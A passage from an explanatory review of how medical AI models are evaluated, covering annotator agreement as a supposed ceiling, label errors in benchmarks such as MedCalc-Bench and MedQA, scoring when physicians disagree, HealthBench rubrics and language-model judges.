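The annotators' agreement was higher than the model's in 8 of the 54 combinations, and in all 8 the model lacked the second variable. In seven of them the model was also noisy. In the eighth, the model was consistent, but the missing variable had its largest weight and the annotators were unbiased and at their least noisy. The model scored higher in the other 46, but this is little evidence of how often real models beat annotator agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose the weights of the missing variable so that both outcomes would occur.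 The simulations explain why agreement seemed to be a ceiling for so long. Older clinical models used simple features and missed much of what annotators understood, so they usually scored below agreement.

### A model more accurate than its training labels

A related belief is that a model cannot be more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Accuracies of Training Labels and Machine Learning Models* (Cheng, Shao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on delirium, a state of acute confusion that clinicians often describe without naming. Reviewers had read the records of 21,458 high-risk patients at US veterans' hospitals, with one reviewer per case. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in those patients' notes. They also spent several weeks agreeing on expert labels for 100 documents, which they used to check both the reviewers and the models.

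The reviewers' labels were 80% accurate, and the best model, trained on such labels, was 88% accurate. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Delirium found (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels | 14 | 14 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Best model | 11 | 3 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Always answering "no" | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

The model was more accurate because it raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed nine cases of delirium and the reviewers missed six. It isn't clearly better for a hospital that wants to find delirium. The eight-point difference is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 documents.

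A model can be more accurate than its training labels if their errors are random. If reviewers correctly label 80 of 100 similarly worded notes, a model that learns the majority reading can get all 100 right. Systematic errors don't cancel out like this. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this difference by corrupting up to 40% of the training labels in simulated data. When 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong, models were often more accurate than their labels, and they did better with random errors than with systematic ones. With systematic errors, accuracy dropped slightly at the largest training size, apparently because the models were learning the errors. When 5% of the labels were wrong, the models usually stayed below the labels' 95% accuracy because of other noise in the data.

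The delirium study also shows how agreement can overstate accuracy. In routine checks, a second reader agreed with the original reviewer on 92% of cases. If two readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on only 68% of cases. The figures come from different samples, and reviewers judged whole cases while the experts judged single documents. Even so, the gap suggests that reviewers made many of the same mistakes.

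### What agreement does limit

Agreement is still a useful predictor of a model's score. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, annotator F1 and model F1 had a correlation of 0.48 across runs. Boguslav and Cohen found a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the published systems they collected, including those that scored below agreement.

Errors in the reference labels also limit the score an accurate model can get. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. Resnik and Lin made a similar point about measurement, but this limit isn't the same number as the agreement between annotators.

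Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the difference for essays that two people mark on a numerical scale. Each mark is a true score plus a random error, and the reference label is the average of the two marks. The label's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores. A model that predicts every true score has a correlation with the labels equal to the square root of that reliability.

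Suppose the true scores and each marker's errors both have a variance of 1. The two markers' scores then have a correlation of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50. If the label is the average of their two marks, the error variance halves and the label's reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A perfect model then has a correlation of √0.67 = 0.82 with the label, and a model with errors as large as one marker's has a correlation of √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. Uto calls these two values the theoretical ceiling and the human-like ceiling.

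Uto then simulated 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10 and measured agreement with a weighted kappa. At the highest noise level, agreement between the two markers was 0.482, but agreement between the true scores and the averaged marks was 0.797, so a model that stopped improving at 0.48 would be far from the limit.

The gap widens as more people contribute to the label. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged the fluency of language learners. Pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.39, while a single rater had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus. The theoretical maximum for a model was about 0.99. A model scoring 0.70 would be above both human figures and could still improve considerably.

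### Mistakes that follow from the ceiling

One mistake is to declare a task solved once a model's score matches the level of agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, who decided that models had reached the ceiling on older word-similarity tests and paid for a new dataset. Abandoning a usable dataset would be even more wasteful in medicine, where experts' time is expensive.

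An average score close to annotator agreement can also hide serious failures on individual variables. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 models on pathology and radiology reports in three languages. They concluded that ambiguity in the task, rather than the models, often sets the performance ceiling. On melanoma reports, the top-ranked model averaged 0.81, compared with annotator agreement of 0.76. For metastases in the sentinel lymph node, the model scored 0.92 and agreement was 0.60, so agreement was not a ceiling for that variable. On whether a report was a revision, the model scored only 0.30 and agreement was 0.59, so it still had much room to improve on the same labels.

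Another problem with those comparisons is that they favour the model. Spaanderman and colleagues scored the models against consensus labels, but measured the annotators against each other before they had reached a consensus, and adjudication removes errors from the labels. Suppose an equally accurate third expert settles the disagreements between the two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and agree on 82% of items. The final labels are then right on 97% of items. A model that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores 88% against those labels, so it appears to beat the annotators by six points although it is no more accurate than they are.

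In *Machine learning-enabled systematic review on coded healthcare data in heart failure research*, two reviewers had an average kappa of 0.79 with each other and 0.90 with the adjudicator. The model scored slightly lower in both cases, with 0.78 against the reviewers before adjudication and 0.87 after it. Comparing the model's 0.87 with the reviewers' 0.79 would make the model look better than the reviewers.

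The same mismatch can make a weak model seem close to the best achievable performance. Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, trained a model to mark medical and identifying phrases in Japanese hospital records. It reached an F1 of 0.557, which they describe as within 0.036 of the "IAA ceiling" of 0.593, the F1 between two annotators. However, they scored the model against labels the two annotators had reconciled.

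The annotators had marked 861 and 904 phrases, about 523 of which were identical, and the reconciled set contained 955. If they kept every identical phrase and took the rest from one annotator or the other, their average F1 against the final labels would be about 0.80. That figure is biased in the annotators' favor because they wrote the labels, but it suggests that the model trailed them by much more than 0.036.

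Comparing a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa is just as misleading. In the earlier example of notes about falls, annotators A and B had an F1 of 0.727 and a kappa of 0.625. A model that agreed with A as well as B did would also have an F1 of 0.727, and would seem to beat the annotators by 0.10. Boguslav and Cohen note that researchers justify this comparison because kappa and F1 converge when annotators mark phrases, but that argument doesn't apply to yes/no labels for whole notes.

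Which of two tasks has higher annotator agreement can depend on the measure. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a second annotator matched the first on every field in 75.5% of breast reports and 83.3% of kidney reports, but the average kappa was higher for the breast reports, at 0.87 compared with 0.78.

A score above the agreement between annotators doesn't show that a model is superhuman either. It may be due to chance, as in *American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (Pabalan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a study of grading how ill patients are before surgery. From 50 charts, the researchers calculated a "theoretical performance ceiling" of 0.59, the average macro F1 between pairs of anesthesiologists. GPT-4o scored 0.642 on one set of 500 patients and 0.493 on another.

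Pabalan and colleagues traced the higher score to the most severe grade in that set, which had only two patients. GPT-4o got both right, and its F1 of 1.00 on that grade raised the macro average. Without that grade, its score was about 0.55. The ceiling was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.70.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) proposes treating any score above an estimated ceiling as a sign of a possible problem. The method estimates the ceiling from half of each item's annotators and scores the model against the other half. If the model scores clearly above the ceiling, the researchers check for a ceiling estimate that was too low, test labels that leaked into training, or a mismatch in scoring. This is sensible if the ceiling is calculated properly, but agreement between two annotators is too low to serve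 as that ceiling.

A model that agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other may still make worse errors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) compares two hypothetical automated judges that check 100 AI-written notes for missing emergency instructions. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes, but the first misses all five unsafe notes, while the second catches them and raises five false alarms.

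A fairer comparison scores the model and a person against the same labels, using someone who didn't help make them. For *EPPC-CARE* (2026), a system that labels messages between patients and clinicians, an expert annotated 100 test messages without seeing the reference labels. The researchers then measured how closely the expert and the system each matched those labels.

Other researchers test whether a model could replace an annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to do at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly samples three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls meaningfully. Both tests use human labels as the standard, so a model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes can still pass.

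## What happens to scores when the reference labels are wrong?

If a reference label is wrong, a model loses a point for the correct answer and gains one for repeating the error. Wrong labels therefore lower the scores of accurate models relative to models that share the errors, and a less accurate model can rank first.

### How a less accurate model can rank first

Suppose 70 of the 1,000 labels in a test are wrong. Model A answers 980 items correctly, including all 70 mislabelled ones. Model B answers 950 correctly, and on half of the mislabelled items it gives the same wrong answer as the label.

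| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 930 correctly labelled items | 910 | 915 |
| Right answers on the 70 mislabelled items | 70 | 35 |
| Answers that repeat a wrong label | 0 | 35 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Score | 91% | 95% |

A matches 910 labels and B matches 915 + 35 = 950. A is three points more accurate than B but scores four points lower.

A model's score equals its true accuracy, minus the share of items where it is right and the label is wrong, plus the share where it repeats a wrong label. Model A loses 7 points and gains none, while model B loses 3.5 and gains 3.5. If neither model repeated any wrong labels, both would lose about 7 points and A would stay ahead.

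Discarding the mislabelled items still leaves the models in the wrong order. A scores 97.8% and B 98.4% on the remaining 930 items, because A's whole advantage was on the discarded items. A ranks first only if someone corrects the labels.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. For a model that gets half the items wrong, 70 wrong labels account for only a small part of its lost points. For A, 70 of the 90 answers marked wrong are right. The best models also tend to have similar scores, so a small distortion can change their order. Since no model can score above 93% on this test without repeating wrong labels, a score of 95% is evidence that a model has learned some of the labeling errors.

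Label error rates of a few percent are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used machine-learning test sets. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that they also found that a few percent more errors could reverse which of two models ranked higher.

Training and test labels usually come from the same annotators, guidelines or software, so they contain the same systematic errors. A model fine-tuned on the training set can learn these errors and get credit for repeating them on the test set. A model that never saw the training set, or was trained on a corrected version, gets no such credit. Random errors matter much less, as in the delirium study.

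Researchers increasingly reuse benchmarks for training. Warner and colleagues packaged eight of their benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when its answer is judged correct.

### Recomputing the labels of MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether a model can read a patient's case and calculate one of 55 medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness. The cases come from journal articles, not hospital notes. GPT-3.5 matched cases with scores, GPT-4 extracted the values, and scripts calculated the reference labels. The benchmark's makers also reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand.

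Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked these labels in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google with access to web search, examined each label and the values behind it. The researchers ran it five times per item and flagged a label if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%.
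2. The same model then calculated each answer from the case and the question alone, without seeing the original label. It could search the web, run code, or answer that the score was impossible to calculate. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, or three with a fourth close by. This produced 887 new labels and left 160 items undecided.
3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the items on which the old and new labels differed most, with one physician per item. For most items they saw neither label.

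Of the 887 new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, the benchmark's tolerance, and another 66 were "unanswerable". Together these make up 27.3% of the test set. An earlier review by clinicians, cited by Ye and colleagues, had recommended removing only 10.3% of the items.

One error concerns the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure used to investigate acidic blood. It is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, plus 2.5 for every unit by which albumin falls below 4. The patient's values gave 136 − 101 − 5 = 30 before the correction. The case didn't report albumin, but GPT-4 had recorded the hemoglobin value of 17.1 as albumin, so the label was 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. The right response was that the corrected gap can't be calculated. Another item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low. In a third item, the script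 for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one component twice.

The physicians' answers matched the new labels on 37 of the 50 items and the original labels on 10. Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum, but the physicians' results suggest a somewhat lower figure for the flagged labels. If 80% of all 286 flagged labels are wrong, as in the physicians' sample, the errors number about 229, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the 160 undecided items, which are probably harder than average, would raise the total.

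Some items have no single right answer. Many cases cover weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. The factor for converting high doses of methadone to morphine is 12 in older US guidance and 4.7 in current guidance.

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 relabelled items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the corrected ones. The increase differed by up to seven points between models, about as much as the spread of their original scores, so it was large enough to change their ranking.

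The true effect may be smaller than 16 to 23 points. The 887 items are those on which Gemini's answers were mostly consistent, so they are probably easier than the rest. Other language models may also make some of the same mistakes as Gemini.

Ye and colleagues also tested the effect on training. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items, rewarding one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Everything else was identical.

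| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items with recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both comparisons favour the second copy. The 50 items are those on which the two sets of labels differed most, so the choice of training labels matters more there than usual. On the 887 items, the test labels come from the same process as the second copy's training labels, so that copy may get credit for repeating Gemini's errors, as model B does in the example above. On MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, which are more neutral tests because their labels come from other sources, the second copy led by only about one point. Better labels clearly improved performance on the disputed calculations but made little difference elsewhere.

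MedCalc-Bench has gone through several revisions since November 2025. Ye and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a revised one. The revision replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations, so corrected labels may explain only part of the rise. MedCalc-Bench scores are hard to interpret without a version number, which Anthropic omitted when it published its own results.

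### Patient identifiers that the annotators missed

In de-identification, the usual label error is a missed identifier. When annotators overlook one, a model that removes it is marked as making a false positive, so it scores lower than a less thorough model that leaves the identifier in the note and is not penalized.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI...* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports many such omissions in 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. They discussed doubtful cases with an oncologist, but no two annotators labelled the same note independently, so there is no agreement figure.

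The researchers tested eight language models with three prompts. The first listed the 18 types of identifier in the US privacy rules. The second added local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH" and the names of its buildings. The third also included a warning against removing harmless details such as drug doses.

The models removed 414 apparent identifiers that were missing from the reference labels. An expert reviewed 49 of these, covering 22 terms, and confirmed that all were identifiers. The researchers then marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes on which the models and labels differed most. This added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531, so the annotators had missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes.

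The corrections changed which prompt looked best. On the original labels for all 100 notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest F1, scored 0.918 with the first prompt and 0.893 with the third. On the ten corrected notes, it scored 0.907 with the third prompt and lower with the first.

Nearly all of the change came from recall. On the ten notes, the first prompt's recall was 0.972 with the original labels and 0.847 with the corrected ones. Both figures mean it found about 1,490 identifiers, so it had missed almost all of the 227 identifiers added in the correction. The third prompt's recall with the corrected labels was 0.981. A hospital relying on the original labels to prepare notes for release would have favoured the prompt that left more identifying details in the text.

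Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours the models. They chose the notes with the most disagreement and added only terms that the models had found. They also wrote the second and third prompts after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so those prompts named the kinds of terms that the expert later added to the labels. The results show that the original labels were incomplete and that this can reverse a comparison. They don't show how often annotators miss identifiers across the whole set, because the expert didn't review the other 365 candidates and the 49 weren't a random sample.

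### Questions that every model missed

Exam questions come with an official answer, or key, which can also be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for suspect keys among 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exam. All twelve of their main models missed the same 107 questions, or 3.5% of the total. The share was 8.4% in PubMedQA and 4.8% in MedMCQA, but only 0.9% in MedQA.

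On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key. If the models had picked at random among the other options, this would have happened on about 20. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Some MedMCQA questions had garbled options, and one referred to a figure that the dataset doesn't include.

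Agreement among models doesn't prove that a key is wrong, because a well-written wrong option can mislead them all, and models trained on similar web pages can learn the same mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107 questions, together with 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve had answered correctly. They shuffled the three groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor chose its own answer before judging the key. Each flag stood only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, also rejected the key.

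| Questions | Audited | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Question ambiguous or flawed | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 65 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 60 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flagged keys were judged wrong or outdated. The other 100 belonged to questions that had more than one defensible answer or some other flaw.

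Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models that had been tied now differed by 0.3 points. This is reassuring, but removing questions is a weaker test than correcting their answer keys, as the case of models A and B showed.

The 107 questions that every model missed can't affect the ranking under the current keys, because every model loses the same number of points on them. But accepting a second answer on some of the 60 flagged questions where the leading models disagree could change the order at the top. Those 60 questions make up 2% of the set, and the four leading models are within about 1.5 points of each other. No physician has yet decided which answers deserve credit.

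### Do these audits favour the models?

One objection to all three audits is that they look for errors mainly where a model disagrees with the label. They therefore find errors that lower the model's score but miss those that raise it, because there is no disagreement to investigate when a model repeats a wrong label.

Suppose auditors in the earlier example check only the 50 items on which model B disagrees with the labels. They correct the wrong labels on 35 items that B answered correctly, and B's score rises from 95% to 98.5%. Its true accuracy is still 95%, because B repeats another 35 wrong labels that the auditors did not check, and those answers are still scored as correct. B's score matched its true accuracy before the corrections and now overstates it by 3.5 percentage points.

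Using several models to check disagreements helps if at least one of them avoids the mistake. Running the same model five times, as in the MedCalc-Bench audit, helps less, because it can remove random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

A similar bias can arise without any audit when a language model grades free-text answers. Warner and colleagues noticed that some recent models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers while grading, which they call both a benefit and an issue. The grader may then credit a correct answer despite a wrong reference, but it may also credit a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

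Reviewers who know which answer came from a strong model may defer to it, so blind review answers part of the objection. Ye and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having three physicians calculate the answers themselves, and the physicians rejected 13 of the 50 new labels. But all three co-wrote the study, and no second physician checked their answers. In the de-identification study, the expert judged terms that the models had already flagged. Mixing in harmless terms would have shown whether the expert was inclined to say yes.

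To find the label errors that blind review of disagreements misses, auditors need to check a random sample of the items on which model and label agree. Model B agrees with 950 labels, 35 of them wrong, so a random 100 should contain about four errors. That would suggest about 38 errors in the 950 and bring the estimate of B's accuracy back down from 98.5% to about 95%.

Of the three audits, only Nananukul and Kejriwal's included such a sample, with 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. The auditor flagged none of them, which suggests that it wasn't just rejecting keys at random. But with a sample of 60, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or roughly 70 of the 1,448 questions. The auditor was also a language model, and may make the same mistakes as the others. In the same study, a veterinarian checked the grading of 50 randomly chosen free-text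 answers and thought that two of the keys looked wrong.

Palacios and colleagues didn't reread their notes for identifiers that both the annotators and the models had missed. In MedCalc-Bench, the original and recomputed labels agreed on 601 items, and no physician checked any of them. GPT-4 had extracted the values for the original labels and Gemini had produced the recomputed ones, so if both models misread a note in the same way, the wrong label would look confirmed. The physicians reviewed 50 disputed items, and reviewing a random 50 of the 601 would have taken them about as long.

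## How can answers be scored when physicians disagree about them?

Competent physicians often read the same facts and choose different labels when judging how severe or urgent a case is, what the best next step would be, or how good a written answer is. An audit can't correct such labels the way it can correct a miscalculated coma score. Two physicians may agree about everything in a patient's record and still differ on whether to order a scan today, because one worries more about missing a rare disease and the other about needless tests.

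Suppose a woman writes to her clinic that she has had a headache for two days, somewhat worse than her usual migraines. Of five physicians who read the message, three would send her to the emergency department today and two would book an appointment this week. A benchmark with one label per item records "emergency". This discards the two other votes and the reasons behind them, so the item looks the same as one on which all five agreed.

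### Five ways to score a three-to-two split

Suppose three models give "emergency" a probability of 99%, 60% and 40%, so the third one's answer is "appointment". Their results depend on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | Model at 99% | Model at 60% | Model at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Adjudication, if the expert sides with the two | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
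| Dropping disputed items | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Cross-entropy with the votes (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average agreement with the five physicians | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Majority vote is simple, and it gives credit for matching the larger group's answer, however small that group's lead. When the lead is small, a different panel could easily produce a different label. If 60% of all physicians would choose "emergency" and the rest "appointment", a new panel of five would have a majority for "appointment" 32% of the time.

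Adjudication can improve on a majority vote if a dissenting physician noticed something the others overlooked, such as a blood thinner on the patient's medication list. If the physicians differ only in how cautious they are, the label reflects the adjudicator's level of caution, and models with a similar level of caution score higher. Readers can't tell from the final label which happened.

Dropping disputed items, as PubMedQA did, can raise scores. Suppose physicians agree on 80 of 100 messages, and a model matches the majority on 76 of those and 12 of the other 20. It scores 88% on the full set and 95% without the disputed messages.

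For *MedPRMBench*, a test of whether models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 14,982 candidate items. The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded the 1,600 items whose corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections were probably physicians' mistakes, but others may have concerned errors that language models miss, which are especially valuable in a test of language models.

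Scoring against the distribution of labels keeps all five votes. The target is 0.6 for "emergency" and 0.4 for "appointment". If a model gives "emergency" a probability of q, then

cross-entropy = −[0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lowest possible value is 0.67, when q is 0.6. The model at 99% does worst because it has almost ruled out an answer that two of the five physicians gave. The model at 40% does better, even though it prefers the minority's answer. That makes sense if the aim is to represent medical opinion, but less so if the clinic has to act on the answer.

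Cross-entropy also penalises equally large errors unequally. If 60% of physicians choose an answer, predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally far from that share but score 0.98 and 0.87. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of how NLP researchers handle disagreement, cites work that criticises the measure for this. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If 80% of all physicians would choose "emergency", one panel in five would split three to two in its favour. Some of the spread in votes is also noise. In research that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time.

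The last option is to score the model against each physician separately. "Emergency" matches three of the five, the most any answer can match on this item, so the average still favours the majority. But separate scores over many items show which physicians the model resembles. A model that agrees with the most cautious physician on 95% of messages and with the least cautious on 60% is cautious, but the average score would not show this. However, each physician has to label many items.

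A more lenient rule accepts any answer that at least one physician gave, so both answers to the headache message count as right. The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

### Grading a written answer with a rubric

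A written reply to the woman with the headache could be right about urgency and wrong about painkillers. A rubric splits the overall judgment into criteria, each worth a number of points, and a grader decides whether the answer meets each one.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in total, each worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults.

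Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, includes a worked example in which a woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the net points divided by the 22 positive points available. An answer that ignored her fear and invented clinical information, but was otherwise faultless, would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) ÷ 22 = 0.36.

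Physicians can still disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. The sample answer mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles. One physician might accept this as addressing the woman's fear, while another might expect the answer to acknowledge how she feels. The answer scores 1.00 under the first judgement and 0.73 under the second.

The choice of criteria also affects which kinds of answer score well. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, compared with 0.49 for OpenAI's models of April 2025. The physicians may have scored lower partly because they write shorter replies, which earn fewer points for completeness.

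### How often physicians agree on a criterion

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of answer-criterion pairs.

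This agreement is weaker than it looks, because 77% of all judgments were "met" and many matches would occur by chance. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders. If all of them did, 1,000 cases would produce 2,000 judgments, 460 of them "not met". Of these, 225 would come from split cases and 235 from cases where both physicians said "not met". So when one physician decides that an answer fails a criterion, a second agrees only about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa is about 0.36.

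OpenAI's grader for HealthBench is a language model, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas, citing OpenAI's paper, report that GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, while physicians' macro F1 with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. In OpenAI's paper, physician-physician and model-physician agreement were both between 55% and 75%. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. This check covered only the 34 consensus criteria, not the thousands written for single conversations.

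Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgments and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on physicians' own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate these two, because no physician graded the same case twice.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The rate was almost as low, at 13.4%, when the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a good answer should include the uncertainty. Clearer questions would therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of its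 variation.

OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. OpenAI selected the examples partly because its own models found them difficult. Even so, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In September 2026, OpenAI added a mental health benchmark that it developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Even with an adjudicated rubric, graders may disagree on whether an answer meets its criteria.

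### Should a benchmark keep the disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full set of labels, because it lets researchers distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite evidence that models trained on single labels do poorly on disputed items and often treat them as mislabelled. If a benchmark's only label for the woman with the headache is "emergency", a model gets no credit for correctly telling her that physicians would differ.

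The argument for a single answer is that a clinic has to act. Someone must decide whether the woman goes to the emergency department today and take responsibility for that decision. If a benchmark accepts every answer that some physician would give, models will rarely fail it, and nobody can hold them to a standard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Mutisya and colleagues, who suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled clinical guidelines may increase disagreement. A guideline has an identifiable publisher and can be updated. But guidelines don't cover every case, and they change, as the two conversion factors for methadone in MedCalc-Bench showed.

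A hospital can keep the votes and still choose one answer. A clinic that fears missed emergencies more than wasted visits could treat "emergency" as correct whenever at least two of five physicians choose it. Another clinic could apply a different rule to the same votes. This requires publishing the votes, because they can't be recovered from a majority label. The main drawbacks are the extra labelling and, as Xu and Jurgens note, having to decide whose views to keep. Also, three out of five votes for "emergency" doesn't mean a 60% chance that the patient is seriously ill.

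### Using a language model as the judge

Grading one model on all of HealthBench takes more than 48,000 decisions, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to do it. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), experts took about 62 hours to do the grading, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents.

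The MedThink-Bench benchmark tests whether a judge can assess medical reasoning. It has 500 difficult questions from existing datasets. For each question, two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, and a third settled disagreements. The judge decides whether the model's explanation supports each of these steps. The score is the share of steps supported, so an explanation that supports six of eight steps scores 0.75.

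Zhou and colleagues used this method on explanations from twelve models and compared the results with experts' grading. They also ran the judge without the expert steps, so it had to estimate how many steps the question needed and how many the explanation contained.

| | Judge with expert steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
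| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Kendall's tau compares rankings pair by pair. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means the judge and the experts ranked about 62 of them in the same order. A tau of 0.06 means they agreed on about 35, barely more than the 33 expected by chance. Without the expert steps, the judge scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

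With the steps, the judge's precision averaged 0.849 and its recall 0.839. In one error, it credited an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. The method also depends on a capable judge. Three small Llama models scored one set of explanations between 0.70 and 0.89, while larger judges scored the same set at about 0.52 to 0.55. Because the steps describe one route to the answer, the judge may mark down sound reasoning that follows a different one.

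Across the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, median agreement between judges and experts was 0.83 and median kappa was 0.78, but only 13 and 10 studies, respectively, reported these figures. However, on HealthBench's consensus criteria, a judge that marked every criterion "met" would agree with 77% of physicians' judgments but have a macro F1 of about 0.44. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore reports agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked "met" and "not met". Of the five judges it tested on 6,853 HealthBench cases, GPT-5 marked criteria "met" nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did, while the largest open models did so more often than physicians.

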